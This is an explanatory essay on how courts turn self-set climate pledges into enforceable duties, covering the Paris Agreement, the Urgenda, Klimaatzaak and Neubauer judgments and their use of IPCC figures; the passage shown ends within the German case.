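# How courts turn self-set climate commitments into enforceable duties, and whether promises on frontier AI could be enforced the same way

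## Self-set climate pledges and what a court needs to enforce one

Climate litigation is the use of courts to dispute how governments and companies deal with climate change. In a small group of cases since 2015, judges have ordered governments to do more than they had chosen to, such as cutting emissions by a minimum amount or carrying out a neglected plan. Most of these cases involve a self-set commitment, meaning a target or policy that the government chose for itself. Governments and developers have also made promises about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), largely in their own words, and the climate cases provide a sizeable record of how judges treat such promises.

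The *Paris Agreement*, adopted in 2015 under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), requires each state to file a climate pledge and renew it, but the state writes the pledge, and no article sets a percentage for any country. It is therefore not obvious how a judge can find a state's contribution too small. Yet in January 2026 the Hague District Court found that the Dutch government had violated the rights of people on Bonaire, a Caribbean island that belongs to the Netherlands. One ground was that Dutch climate policy did not make an equitable contribution to the worldwide effort to hold warming to 1.5°C. The government has appealed, according to Setzer and Higham in the London School of Economics' 2026 survey of climate litigation.

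Such cases are rare. Setzer and Higham count more than 3,600 climate cases in 62 countries since 1986, of which 2,078 are in the United States. Their count includes any proceeding, even a complaint to a regulator, in which climate science, policy or law is a material issue, so it also covers suits that aim to block climate policy. Government framework cases, which challenge the overall ambition or implementation of a state's climate policy, are a small part of the total. Claimants filed at least 163 of them between 2015 and 2025, about 6 percent of all climate cases in those years. Of the 49 that have reached a country's highest court, 18 ended in favour of climate action. Totals vary considerably between databases. For Brazil, *Let the courts decide?*, by Bookman, Doyle and colleagues, counts 88 cases as of mid-2025, while Setzer and Higham, who also draw on national databases, count 354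 as of the end of that year.

### What the Paris Agreement fixes and what it leaves open

A pledge under the Paris Agreement is formally called a nationally determined contribution. Under Article 4, each party "shall" prepare, communicate and maintain successive contributions, file a new one every five years, and pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving them. The drafters used a softer verb for the content of these pledges, writing that each new one "will" go further than the last and reflect the party's "highest possible ambition", in the light of its national circumstances. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, by contrast, negotiators wrote numerical limits for industrialised countries into the treaty itself.

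The Paris Agreement relies on public scrutiny to check what states are doing. States report their emissions and progress, and technical experts review the reports. Every five years, starting in 2023, the parties hold a "global stocktake", which assesses their collective progress toward the treaty's goals but not the progress of individual countries. Article 15 sets up a compliance committee that must work in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" way. No one in this process can order a state to raise its target.

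States' disagreement over how freely they can choose the content of their pledges reached the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, when the UN General Assembly asked it for an advisory opinion on climate obligations. Just Security reports that the United States and Kuwait argued that the content of a pledge cannot be reviewed. In July 2025, the judges unanimously disagreed. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025), they held that content is not entirely up to the parties and that each must do its utmost to make its pledge as ambitious as it can. The exact standard varies with a country's past emissions and level of development. States still have discretion over how they cut emissions, according to the United Nations University's account of the opinion.

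In the opinion, the International Court of Justice distinguished obligations of result, which a state breaches by failing to bring about the required outcome, from obligations of conduct, which it breaches by failing to use all the means at its disposal. Filing a pledge looks like an obligation of result, since a state has either filed one or it has not. Pursuing measures "with the aim of achieving" the pledge looks more like an obligation of conduct, so a state that misses its target after a real effort may have broken no rule. Token compliance satisfies neither kind of obligation. The judges wrote of the parent convention, the UNFCCC, that a state does not meet a duty to adopt climate policies by adopting them "as a mere formality".

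An advisory opinion does not bind states. The General Assembly welcomed this one in May 2026 by 141 votes to 8, with the United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia voting against. Most of the best-known national judgments date from before 2025 and predate the opinion, so the judges in those cases relied on other legal authority.

### Where the binding rules come from

Buser (2023), in *National climate litigation and the international rule of law*, found that national courts seldom applied the climate treaties as rules in their own right. The courts used them mainly to interpret national constitutions and regional human rights law. So the judge enforces a duty that existed before the pledge, and the treaty and the pledge help to determine what that duty requires on emissions. Buser adds that the resulting law is fragmented and covers only a few states, most of them in Western Europe.

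Part of the reason is how treaties enter domestic law. In monist countries, courts can apply a treaty without further legislation. The Netherlands is monist, and under its constitution treaty provisions that are "binding on all persons" apply directly. Dutch courts treat the European Convention on Human Rights this way, but not the UNFCCC or the Paris Agreement. In dualist countries such as the United Kingdom, a ratified treaty gives nobody a right to sue until parliament puts it into a statute. The British parliament did this for most of the Convention rights in the Human Rights Act 1998 but has not done so for the Paris Agreement, so a claimant in London who wants to rely on a climate target looks first to domestic legislation. The distinction is less sharp in practice, because judges in both kinds of country may interpret a domestic rule in the light of a treaty they cannot apply directly.

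The European Convention on Human Rights matters so much here because it binds 46 European states and has its own court, the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Because the Convention contains no right to a healthy environment, climate claimants rely on Article 2 (the right to life) and Article 8 (the right to respect for private and family life and the home). They also use Article 6 (the right to a fair hearing) when national courts have refused to consider a claim.

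Articles 2 and 8 forbid the state to do harm itself, and the European Court of Human Rights has long held that they also create positive obligations, which are duties to act to protect a right. A state may breach Article 8, for example, if it does nothing while a factory poisons the neighbourhood. In *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland* (2024), the court extended this reasoning to the serious effects of climate change on people's lives, health and well-being.

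States have some discretion in how they meet a positive obligation, which the European Court of Human Rights calls the margin of appreciation. In the Swiss case, the court gave states a reduced margin over whether to combat climate change and what aims to set, and a wide margin over the means. The reduced margin over aims is in tension with the design of the Paris Agreement, under which each state sets its own aim.

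A court that accepts all of this still has to decide how much action is enough, and for that judges turn to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The UN's environment and weather agencies founded the panel in 1988. It does no research of its own; volunteer scientists assess the published literature, and member governments then approve each report's summary line by line. Bookman and colleagues stress that the governments endorsing its conclusions range from oil exporters to small island states, which makes it awkward for any of them to contest those conclusions in court. In 1995 the panel wrote only that the evidence suggested "a discernible human influence" on the climate; by 2021 it called human-caused warming "unequivocal". In November 2024 the ICJ judges met privately with the panel's chair and eight other climate scientists, which Carbon Brief's *ICJ* calls an unusual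 move.

Bookman and colleagues cite the IPCC's estimate that global emissions must fall 43 percent below 2019 levels by 2030 to keep the 1.5°C goal within reach. The IPCC does not specify how much of that cut each country, such as Belgium or Brazil, should make, and this limit matters in almost every case.

### The five things a claim needs

To win an order against a government, a claimant needs standing, a binding legal basis, a standard for judging the government's conduct, a breach attributable to the government, and a remedy that the court may order. The Bonaire case has all five, though the appeal could change that.

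Standing is a claimant's entitlement to bring the case. Courts usually require claimants to have a sufficient interest of their own. Because climate change affects everybody, the defendant can argue that the claimant is no worse off than the rest of the public. According to Bookman and colleagues, standing and causation kept most climate grievances out of court for decades. Some legal systems avoid the standing problem by letting an association sue on behalf of others, as Greenpeace Netherlands did for the island's residents in the Bonaire case. Setzer and Higham attribute the low success rate in North America partly to restrictive standing rules.

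The legal hook is a rule that binds the defendant and that the judge has the power to apply. It may be a constitutional right, a human rights treaty with domestic force, a statute, or a duty of care (the private-law duty to take reasonable care not to harm others). A Paris pledge alone is rarely enough. The Bonaire claimants relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 14, which prohibits discrimination.

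A yardstick is an external standard, usually scientific, against which a court can measure whether conduct is enough. Without one, a judge enforcing a duty to take adequate measures has nothing to compare the government's policy with. In the Bonaire case, the yardstick was the 1.5°C limit together with the idea of an equitable contribution to meeting it. The equitable contribution is the difficult part, because a country's fair share of a global reduction depends on the rule used to divide it, and there are several respectable rules. Equal emissions per person gives the Netherlands a different share than a rule based on historical responsibility does, so a judge who picks between them is doing something that looks much like making policy.

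Next the claimant must show a breach and tie it to the defendant. Governments commonly answer that their country emits too little to make a difference. Dutch judges rejected this "drop in the ocean" defence, reasoning that every reduction helps and that one state's failure does not excuse another's. The proof required also depends on what the claimant asks for. Someone who wants compensation has to trace a particular loss to particular emissions, which is hard because greenhouse gases from every source mix in the atmosphere. A claimant who only wants the government to act can often succeed by showing a real risk and an inadequate response to it.

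Finally, the court must be able to order something useful. It might declare that the government has acted unlawfully, quash a plan, give parliament a deadline for a new law, or set a minimum figure. The separation of powers objection, that the question is for parliament or government and not a court to decide, has most force here. It grows stronger as an order moves from requiring a plan towards setting a number or naming a policy. The Hague court ordered the state to bring its emissions measures into line with international standards and to adopt and implement a plan by 2030 for adapting Bonaire to climate change.

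### What a pledge can do in court

A pledge is useful mainly for the middle three requirements, since it doesn't help with standing and helps only a little with remedy. Lawyers have used pledges in four ways to meet those three requirements.

| Job of the pledge | How it helps the claimant | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the duty | The target is in a statute, so a government that ignores it breaks the law | In 2020 Ireland's Supreme Court quashed a government plan that lacked the detail Ireland's own climate act required |
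| Evidence of what is necessary | The government once accepted that a certain effort was needed | In *Urgenda*, Dutch courts held against the state that it had earlier pursued a steeper cut for 2020 |
| Baseline for consistency | Near-term policy does not fit the government's own long-term goal | In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court tested the country's emission limits up to 2030 against what would have to follow them |
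| Admission that a risk is known | The government cannot claim that the harm was unforeseeable | In 2021 the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child reasoned that states which had signed climate treaties could foresee the harm to children |

The committee in the last example is a treaty body, not a court, and it dismissed the children's complaint because they had not gone to their national courts first. Its reasoning on foreseeability is still a clear example of a promise serving as an admission.

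These four uses of a pledge differ most when a government changes its mind. If the pledge is the source of the duty, parliament can end the duty by amending the statute. If the pledge is only evidence, the underlying right survives the change, the old figure stays on the record, and the government has to explain why less is now enough. A government whose policy fails a consistency test can in principle pass it by lowering the long-term goal, unless a constitution or treaty fixes that goal. An admission is the hardest of the four to take back, because the state still knows about the danger.

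Making promises enforceable could lead governments to promise less. Buser warns that if national judges read climate treaties too ambitiously, governments could withdraw from their obligations or limit them. The Paris Agreement offers only modest protection against this. Article 4 allows a party to adjust its pledge at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition" and does not mention lowering it. But a state can also leave the treaty, and in January 2025 President Trump began withdrawing the United States for the second time.

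## Urgenda: how a Dutch pledge and a scientific range became a 25 percent floor

In November 2012 Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, asked the prime minister to commit the Netherlands to cutting its greenhouse gas emissions to 40 percent below 1990 levels by 2020. The state secretary for the environment replied that she shared its concerns, and that a cut of 25 to 40 percent had always been the aim of collective international action. Urgenda then sued the State on behalf of itself and 886 individuals, seeking a cut of 40 percent or, failing that, at least 25 percent.

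In June 2015 The Hague District Court (2015) ordered the State to cut Dutch emissions to at least 25 percent below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) describes this as the first decision by any court to make a state limit greenhouse gases on grounds other than a statute. The State lost appeals in 2018 and 2019, which left the order unchanged but altered its legal basis.

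By the time of the appeal, the two sides disagreed mainly about the target for 2020. Both accepted that the Netherlands had to cut emissions by 80 to 95 percent by 2050, and Urgenda was content with the government's new target of 49 percent for 2030. For 2020, the State would commit to no more than the 20 percent that the European Union had promised as a bloc. The table converts the competing percentages into tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that counts every greenhouse gas by its warming effect. It uses the 1990 total of about 224.5 million tonnes, which the District Court took from a European emissions database.

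| Cut by 2020 | Reduction from 1990 (million tonnes a year) | Emissions left in 2020 (million tonnes) | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44.9 | 179.6 | EU-wide pledge, applied here to Dutch emissions for comparison |
| 25% | 56.1 | 168.4 | The court order |
| 30% | 67.3 | 157.1 | Dutch target until 2011 |
| 40% | 89.8 | 134.7 | Urgenda's main claim |

The gap between 20 and 25 percent is therefore about 11 million tonnes a year, or 0.02 percent of world emissions in 2012. These figures are approximate because estimates of 1990 emissions differ. The Dutch cabinet equated the 30 percent target it adopted in 2007 with a ceiling of 150 million tonnes, which implies a 1990 total closer to 214 million.

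### Three judgments and two legal bases

The District Court rejected most of Urgenda's legal grounds. It found that Urgenda had no right to a particular emissions cut under the environmental article of the Dutch constitution, the UNFCCC or EU climate law. It also held that Urgenda could not rely directly on Articles 2 and 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because a foundation is not itself a victim when someone's life or home is in danger.

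That left the Dutch Civil Code, under which anyone who fails to take the care that society expects acts unlawfully. To decide how much care the State owed, the judges adapted the factors from a 1965 case about a man who fell through an open cellar hatch. They asked how serious, foreseeable and likely the harm was and how burdensome the precautions would be, and they allowed for the State's discretion over policy. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Court rules Netherlands must take more action to reduce greenhouse gas emissions*, the two Convention articles helped the judges interpret the State's other duties but did not decide the case.

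The Hague Court of Appeal (2018) based its decision on the Convention. It held that the lower court had misread the victim rule, which governs who may complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Dutch law determines who may sue in the Netherlands, and it lets an interest group pool the claims of the people it represents. Since Dutch residents can invoke Articles 2 and 8 in a Dutch court, Urgenda could do so for them. The appeal judges found a breach of both articles, so they saw no need to discuss the State's objections to the negligence reasoning. They kept the phrase "duty of care" but used it for the State's positive obligations under the Convention, whereas the lower court had used it for a duty in negligence law.

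The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) upheld the order on the basis of the Convention on 20 December 2019. The court reviews questions of law and takes the facts as the lower courts found them.

The change of basis made the order easier to defend. A judge who applies an unwritten standard of care to national climate policy can be accused of making policy. But the Dutch constitution obliges judges to apply the Convention, even over a conflicting Dutch statute, so when the State invoked the separation of powers, the appeal judges could answer that they had no choice. Article 13 of the Convention, which guarantees an effective remedy, gave the Supreme Court another reason to look for a concrete standard.

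### From a danger to "its part"

The European Court of Human Rights requires a state to take suitable measures when it knows of a "real and immediate risk" to people's lives or welfare. The Dutch State argued that climate change was too general and too distant to qualify. The Supreme Court held that a risk is "immediate" if it directly threatens the people concerned, even if it will take decades to materialise, and that the Convention can protect a whole population as well as identifiable individuals. The State did not dispute the danger, which made this finding much easier to reach.

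The Dutch state raised the "drop in the ocean" defence, arguing that its emissions were too small to matter because they were only 0.42 percent of the world total in 2010. The Supreme Court replied that responsibility is partial, so each country must do "its part" and can be held to that part alone. It based this on the UNFCCC, which asks every party to act according to its responsibilities and means, and on the "no harm" principle of international law, under which states must not damage one another. It also cited the UN International Law Commission's example of several states polluting the same river, where each is responsible for its own conduct.

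The judges added that if a small share of global emissions were a defence, nearly every country could use it and nobody would be answerable. They also reasoned that because the remaining carbon budget is limited, each tonne a country avoids leaves a little more of it, so "no reduction is negligible".

None of this produces a percentage. The Supreme Court accepted that dividing the global effort among countries is in principle a political matter, and that governments had never agreed on binding shares. But it held that a court can check whether a state has fallen below the clear lower limit of its share. Where states and scientists broadly agree on how to divide the effort, a judge may treat the least demanding version of that agreement as the country's "minimum fair share". The justices limited this to clear-cut cases.

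### Where the 25 to 40 percent came from

The range comes from a box in the IPCC's fourth assessment report, published in 2007. The box compares emissions in 1990 with what developed and developing countries could emit in 2020 and 2050 if greenhouse gases stabilised at different concentrations. Stabilising at 450 parts per million, the strictest case, required developed countries as a group to cut emissions to 25 to 40 percent below 1990 levels by 2020 and 80 to 95 percent below by 2050. For 550 parts per million the 2020 cut was 10 to 30 percent, and for 650 it was zero to 25 percent.

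So the figure depends on which goal is chosen. The courts used the 450 row because it corresponded to keeping warming below 2°C, which both parties accepted as necessary. Even at that level, the IPCC put the chance of staying below 2°C at only somewhat above 50 percent.

The range is wide partly because the underlying studies used different rules for sharing emissions between rich and poor countries. Its authors left out the extreme cases in which one group makes all the cuts, and they noted that the ranges did not imply political feasibility or reflect differences in cost. The evidence for very strict pathways was also fairly limited. In a related table of the same report, the most stringent class of scenarios rested on six studies, while an intermediate class had 118.

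Governments took up the range almost at once. The action plan they adopted at the Bali climate conference in 2007 called for deep cuts and cited the relevant IPCC pages in a footnote. At Cancún in 2010, the parties to the Kyoto Protocol wrote the figures into a decision, recognising that developed countries "as a group" would have to cut emissions by 25 to 40 percent. The 2011 Durban text specified "at least" 25 to 40 percent, the Doha conference repeated the demand in 2012, and the conferences in Warsaw, Lima and Paris referred back to it. EU institutions called a 30 percent cut scientifically necessary, and the EU offered to make one if other developed countries made comparable efforts. Those countries did not, and the EU's pledge stayed at 20 percent.

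The State correctly argued that none of these conference decisions bound it to the range. The Supreme Court therefore used the common ground method, under which courts interpret the Convention in light of standards that states widely accept, even if those standards do not bind the state concerned. The European Court of Human Rights had set out the method in 2008 in *Demir and Baykara v Turkey*, where it held that a state need not have ratified every instrument used to interpret its Convention duties. It is enough that the instruments show "common ground in modern societies". The Dutch justices concluded that the conference decisions from Bali in 2007 to Paris in 2015, which rested on an IPCC report, met that test.

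The range itself stayed non-binding. It served as the yardstick for whether a developed country's measures for 2020 were "suitable".

### From a group of countries to one

The IPCC's range applied to developed countries as a group, so some could cut emissions by less than the average if others cut by more. The State argued that its only individual obligations were those it had accepted within the EU. These required a 16 percent cut from 2005 levels in sectors such as transport, housing and farming, while heavy industry and power stations came under an EU-wide cap that would fall by 21 percent.

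The Supreme Court replied that the UNFCCC makes each state individually responsible, so the range applies in principle to each member of the group. The treaty allows countries to share out a joint cut unevenly, but the State had not claimed that such an agreement existed for the 25 to 40 percent. It also had not explained why the Netherlands should do less than average. The country was rich, its emissions per person were high, and it was already responsible for one of the larger percentage cuts within the EU. The Court of Appeal had found it reasonable to assume that what applied to the group should apply "at least" to the Netherlands.

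The judges presumed that a wealthy member of the group owed at least the group minimum, and they put the burden on the State to show otherwise. They did not calculate a Dutch fair share under any formula.

### What the abandoned 30 percent target did

Until 2011 the Dutch government aimed to cut emissions by 30 percent by 2020. In October 2009 the environment minister told parliament that developed countries' offers fell short of the 25 to 40 percent cut "necessary to stay on a credible track" for 2°C. After 2011 the government followed the EU's 20 percent target instead. The Court of Appeal found that the government had never justified this change with climate science, although the scientific warnings had become more severe in the meantime.

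In court, the State argued that it could reach the same emissions level by cutting faster after 2020. The judges tested this against the carbon budget. Warming depends on total emissions over time, so two countries that reach the same level in 2050 can cause quite different amounts of damage by then. Delay uses up the budget and makes later cuts steeper, costlier and riskier, as the State accepted.

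The State also relied on the IPCC's fifth assessment report of 2013–2014, which described several routes to 2°C and no longer gave a figure for 2020. But 87 percent of the report's scenarios assumed that people would later remove carbon dioxide from the air. The appeal judges had evidence from European science academies that such technologies had only limited realistic potential, and they would not let the State rely on them.

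The government's later targets also counted against it. It had derived its 2030 target, a 49 percent cut in emissions, from a straight line to a 95 percent cut in 2050. When the appeal judges asked, the State confirmed that this line implied a 28 percent cut by 2020. The State had also been asked to show that a 20 percent policy could still work, and had said little more than that there "are certainly possibilities".

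The old target therefore helped Urgenda by providing evidence that the government had once thought a cut within the range necessary, and had read the group range as a guide for the Netherlands individually. The judges also tested the State's consistency by comparing its reduced target of 20 percent with the old one. When the State complained that little time remained before the end of 2020, the Court of Appeal noted that it had worked towards 30 percent for years.

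The Dutch 30 percent target was evidence in the case, but it was not the source of the duty. If it had been, the courts would naturally have ordered a 30 percent cut, and the government could have ended its obligation by dropping the target in 2011. The courts instead ordered 25 percent, a figure the Netherlands had never adopted as its own target. Without the 30 percent target, Urgenda would still have had the Convention, the international consensus and the State's plans for 2030 and 2050, but it would have lacked its best evidence that the State knew it should do more.

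The District Court chose 25 percent rather than 30 or 40, holding that the State's discretion ruled out ordering anything above the bottom of the range. Urgenda did not appeal that part of the judgment, so the higher courts could not have raised the figure. The Supreme Court called 25 percent an "absolute minimum".

### Ordering a result without ordering a law

The State's final defence was constitutional. Dutch courts may not order parliament to legislate, and the State said it could not reach 25 percent without new legislation. It therefore argued that an order to reach that figure would in effect be an order to legislate.

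The Supreme Court gave two reasons for the existing rule. It is up to the legislature to decide whether a particular law is desirable, and a statute binds everyone, including people who took no part in the lawsuit. Both reasons apply when a judge dictates what a law must contain, but not in the same way when a judge orders the State to achieve a goal and leaves it to choose the means. The court therefore read the rule narrowly, as barring only orders to pass a law with specific content. The State could close coal plants, tax fuel, subsidise insulation or do something else, and it could decide which of these measures needed a statute.

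The distinction is real, but it protects parliament less than it first appears to. Parliament could still choose among measures, but it could no longer decide that 20 percent was enough. The Supreme Court openly accepted this consequence. It said that government and parliament have wide discretion, and that the courts decide whether they have stayed within the legal limits of that discretion.

In the same judgment, the court said that Articles 2 and 8 of the Convention require a state to take measures but not to guarantee the result. Yet it ordered the State to achieve a specific result, a 25 percent cut in emissions. The best explanation is that the "result" a state need not guarantee is the prevention of dangerous climate change, which no single country can ensure. A 25 percent cut in a country's own emissions is a measure towards that result and is largely within the State's control.

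### How well the derivation holds up

The most serious objection concerns the consensus, because governments repeatedly endorsed the 25 to 40 percent range while promising much less. UNEP estimated in 2013 that developed countries' pledges would cut emissions by only 3 to 16 percent by 2020, and the Doha amendment, which set the next round of binding targets, had not entered into force when the Dutch courts ruled. One can read this record as governments agreeing on what was necessary but deliberately refusing to be bound by it. The Supreme Court remarked that the decisions were non-binding "for obvious political reasons". It also said that state practice counts when a court interprets the Convention, and here that practice supported a lower number than the declarations did.

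The reply is that Urgenda needed a standard for judging whether the State's measures were suitable, not proof that states had agreed to be bound. A government's admission of what is necessary helps supply that standard, even if the government would rather not act on it. Courts had also taken numbers from non-binding sources before. The Supreme Court cited a Croatian case in which the European Court of Human Rights had used the World Health Organization's noise standards. But a noise limit applies directly to each household, whereas the emissions range was for a group of countries and had to be applied to one of them. The conference texts support that step less clearly.

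The State's argument here was stronger than the outcome suggests. Forecasters expected the EU as a whole to cut emissions by 26 to 27 percent by 2020, which was inside the range. If the range applies to the EU as a whole, the Netherlands belonged to a group that was already doing enough. The courts instead treated the forecast as a sign that 25 percent was achievable and that the Dutch were lagging. Their reasoning depends heavily on the State's failure to plead an agreement under which other members would make up the Dutch shortfall. A government with better evidence on burden-sharing might have done better.

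The State also doubted that a Dutch cut would reduce European emissions at all. Under the EU's trading system, a factory in another country can use a permit that a Dutch power station no longer needs, which is known as the waterbed effect. The Court of Appeal said that this argument assumed other countries would use every available permit. Urgenda had submitted reports as evidence that a surplus of permits, together with a reserve that absorbs some of it, would prevent the effect before 2050, and the State had not rebutted them. The State again lost because its evidence was insufficient, so the finding does not settle whether the effect occurs in every trading system.

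A percentage can also be misleading. Between the first judgment and the second, the forecast Dutch cut for 2020 rose from 14–17 percent to 23 percent, mostly because statisticians had revised the figure for 1990 emissions upwards. The Energy Research Centre of the Netherlands warned that the new 23 percent forecast was worse for the climate than the old 17 percent one, because total emissions over the period were higher than it had thought. The Court of Appeal noted the problem but kept the percentage. It held that the remaining uncertainty, a range of 19 to 27 percent, left too great a chance of missing the minimum.

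The derivation is strongest on the points the State had already conceded: the danger, the 2°C goal and the cost of delay. If a government contested those points with evidence, a court would have to rely more on the common ground method than the Dutch courts did.

### A second floor in Belgium

Belgian judges faced a similar claim in *Klimaatzaak* ("climate case"), which a citizens' association of that name brought against the federal state and the country's three regions. In 2021 a Brussels court of first instance found that all four had breached Articles 2 and 8 and the general duty of care in Belgian civil law. But it declined to set a target because it thought the separation of powers forbade it.

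The Brussels Court of Appeal disagreed, and on 30 November 2023 it ordered the federal state, Flanders and the Brussels region to cut emissions by at least 55 percent from 1990 levels by 2030. It found no breach by Wallonia, the third region. The judges relied on both the Convention and civil liability, which the Dutch courts had used one at a time. The 55 percent figure matches the EU's collective target for 2030, so a figure from a group commitment again became a minimum for authorities within the group. The court postponed its decision on penalty payments until later emissions figures were available. Flanders has appealed to the Court of Cassation, Belgium's highest civil court, but the appeal does not suspend the order.

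## Germany and South Korea: testing a climate law against its own long-term goal

The Dutch and Belgian judges measured national policy against a figure from outside national law, and the hardest step was applying a figure set for a group of countries to one country. Constitutional courts in Germany and South Korea largely avoided that step by asking whether the near-term rules in a climate statute fitted the long-term goal in the same statute. Both found that parliament had left too much of the work of cutting emissions to later years without planning for it.

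The German case, *Neubauer*, concerned the Federal Climate Change Act of December 2019. The act required a cut in emissions of at least 55 percent from 1990 levels by 2030 and set annual emission limits for each sector until then. Its stated basis was the Paris temperature limit ("well below" 2°C and preferably 1.5°C) and Germany's commitment to pursue greenhouse gas neutrality by 2050. The act contained no figures for the years after 2030. The government was to set falling annual limits for those years in 2025 by ordinance, a regulation that the executive issues under a statute.

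The complainants included German children, residents of the German coast and islands, two environmental associations, and fifteen people in Bangladesh and Nepal. In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), eight judges unanimously upheld part of the complaints. Hardly anyone in Germany had expected this, according to *Climate Protection Order of the Federal Constitutional Court of Germany*.

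### The claim that failed

The complainants' main argument resembled Urgenda's. They said the state has a duty to protect life, health and property, and that a 55 percent cut was too small to fulfil it. The Federal Constitutional Court agreed that the duty covers climate change, but it reviews compliance with such duties leniently. It finds a breach only if the state has taken no precautions, if its measures are manifestly unsuitable or completely inadequate, or if they fall significantly short of the required protection.

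The act passed this test because it aimed at neutrality, required steady cuts and capped emissions up to 2030. The complainants wanted a strict legal maximum of 1.5°C and cited the IPCC's 2018 report on warming of that amount. The judges pointed out that the report compares the risks at 1.5°C and 2°C, and that deciding how much warming to allow is a value judgment rather than a scientific finding. They also thought adaptation, such as flood protection and open corridors that carry fresh air into cities, might protect health in Germany well enough even at 2°C.

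They were frank about the weakness of the 55 percent target. The government had first adopted it in 2010, when it was presumably trying only to stay below 2°C. Official studies also predicted that existing measures would achieve a cut of just 51 or 52 percent. The court replied that the government still had time to close this gap and that the act obliged it to do so. (Claimants later took that complaint to the administrative courts, relying on the act itself.)

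The complainants in Bangladesh and Nepal also lost. The court left open whether Germany owes them any duty of protection, but found that Germany had not breached any such duty. It reasoned that the duty could not be the same as the one owed to people in Germany, because the German state cannot build dykes or redesign cities abroad.

### How the Paris goal became a constitutional standard

Article 20a of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, requires the state to protect "the natural foundations of life" for present and future generations. It does not give individuals a right, so nobody can bring a constitutional complaint based on it alone. But any law that interferes with a fundamental right must also comply with Article 20a, so a complainant whose fundamental right is affected can invoke the article indirectly.

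The article does not mention climate or temperature, but the Federal Constitutional Court held that it requires climate action and that parliament has the first say on what this means in practice. Parliament had used that power when it made the Paris limit the basis of the 2019 act, so the judges treated the limit as the constitutional standard and tested the rest of the act against it. This treaty goal does not prescribe a cut for any particular country, but it became binding on the German parliament through parliament's own statute.

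The German judges also made it difficult for parliament to pass the test by lowering its long-term goal. They would not treat a weak emissions rule as an implicit change to the goal, because Article 20a calls for legislation, which exposes such choices to public debate. Until parliament changes the goal openly, it "must be held to its own specification". It would also have to justify a weaker goal under Article 20a, unless solid new research showed that warming was less harmful than scientists now fear. Research showing that warming was more harmful could oblige parliament to adopt a stricter goal.

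The 55 percent target for 2030 did not gain the same status, because the judges regarded only the temperature limit as a statement of the overall goal. A government that misses the 2030 target therefore violates the statute, but the miss does not by itself violate the constitution.

### Emissions now, restrictions later

The successful claim was about freedom. Like the Dutch judges, the German court reasoned from the finite carbon budget that any temperature limit implies. Emissions use up that budget permanently, since nobody can yet remove carbon dioxide from the air on a large scale. As the budget shrinks, Article 20a weighs more heavily against activities that cause emissions, and the state has to restrict them more severely. Nearly everything people do still causes emissions directly or indirectly, so the restrictions could affect almost every kind of freedom.

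A law that allows high emissions today therefore partly determines how severe later restrictions will be. The Federal Constitutional Court called this an "advance interference-like effect" on freedom. The state ordinarily has to justify a restriction when it imposes one, but the court demanded a justification in advance because even a successful lawsuit in the 2030s could not remove emissions already in the air.

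Time matters in this argument because it allows people to develop alternatives. A ban on petrol cars restricts drivers little if clean vehicles are cheap and common, but it would be a serious loss of freedom if the country had developed no replacements over the previous decade.

The court derived from this a duty to spread the burden over time. Under the principle of proportionality, which limits every interference with a fundamental right, one generation may not use up much of the budget while making a relatively small share of the cuts if the next generation would then face drastic ones. The complainants called that prospect an "emergency stop". The judges described fundamental rights as "intertemporal guarantees of freedom", meaning that they protect a person's freedom in the future as well as now.

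The individual complainants were asserting their own rights, since they could expect to live under the restrictions of the 2030s. Unborn people have no individual rights under the Basic Law. The individual complainants had standing even though the restrictions would affect everyone, because German law does not require a complainant to be worse off than other people. The associations, which had sued as "advocates of nature", had no standing.

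### What remained of the budget

To judge how large the later burden might be, the court used a calculation by the German Advisory Council on the Environment, an expert body that advises the federal government. The council started from the IPCC's global carbon budgets. The IPCC had estimated that the world could emit 420 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) of carbon dioxide from 2018 onwards and have a 67 percent chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C. For the same chance of staying below 2°C, it could emit 1,170 gigatonnes. The council chose a limit of 1.75°C and gave Germany a share equal to its 1.1 percent of the world's population, which produced a national budget of 6.7 gigatonnes from 2020.

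The act's annual amounts covered all greenhouse gases, so the judges first had to isolate carbon dioxide, which made up about 88 percent of German emissions.

| Step | Gigatonnes |
|---|---|
| All greenhouse gases allowed up to 2030, in carbon dioxide equivalent | about 7 |
| Carbon dioxide within that amount (88%) | about 6.2 |
| National carbon dioxide budget from 2020 | 6.7 |
| Left after 2030 | about 0.5 |

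According to the judgment, less than 1 gigatonne of the budget would be left after 2030, barely enough for another year at the emission levels expected for 2031. Even this is generous, since the act's amounts left out land use and Germany's share of international aviation and shipping. To stay within the budget, the country would have had to become climate neutral almost immediately after 2030, when the act still allowed it to emit 45 percent of its 1990 emissions.

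The court nevertheless refused to treat 6.7 gigatonnes as a binding cap. According to the IPCC, uncertainty about how the climate responds to emissions could by itself change the global budget by 400 gigatonnes in either direction. Germany's 1.1 percent share of that is 4.4 gigatonnes, about eight times the amount left after 2030 in the table. The council had also divided the budget equally per person, but other rules were possible and Article 20a does not prescribe one. Even on the council's figures, the act would nearly exhaust the budget by 2030 but not exceed it. The judges therefore could not find that the emissions allowed up to 2030 violated Article 20a.

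The federal government did not want to draw any conclusions from such uncertain estimates. The judges disagreed, because the true budget could as easily be smaller than 6.7 gigatonnes as larger. They held that Article 20a imposes a "special duty of care" on parliament, which must consider even indications of serious or irreversible harm if they are reliable enough. The council's figure met that standard because it rested on the IPCC's reviewed estimates and a sound method.

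The court therefore accepted the figure as proof of a serious risk, but not as proof that parliament had exceeded a limit. This is reasonable, because the two findings have different consequences. As a binding cap, the figure would have forced parliament to change its 2030 target even though it might be off by more than half, whereas as a warning it only required parliament to prepare for the possibility that it was right.

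### What the German parliament had to add

The preparation that the Federal Constitutional Court required was mainly planning. Parliament had to ensure that targets for the years after 2030 came early enough, and in enough detail, for people and businesses to adjust. If companies know that transport will have only a small emissions allowance from a certain date, they have a reason to develop alternatives before then.

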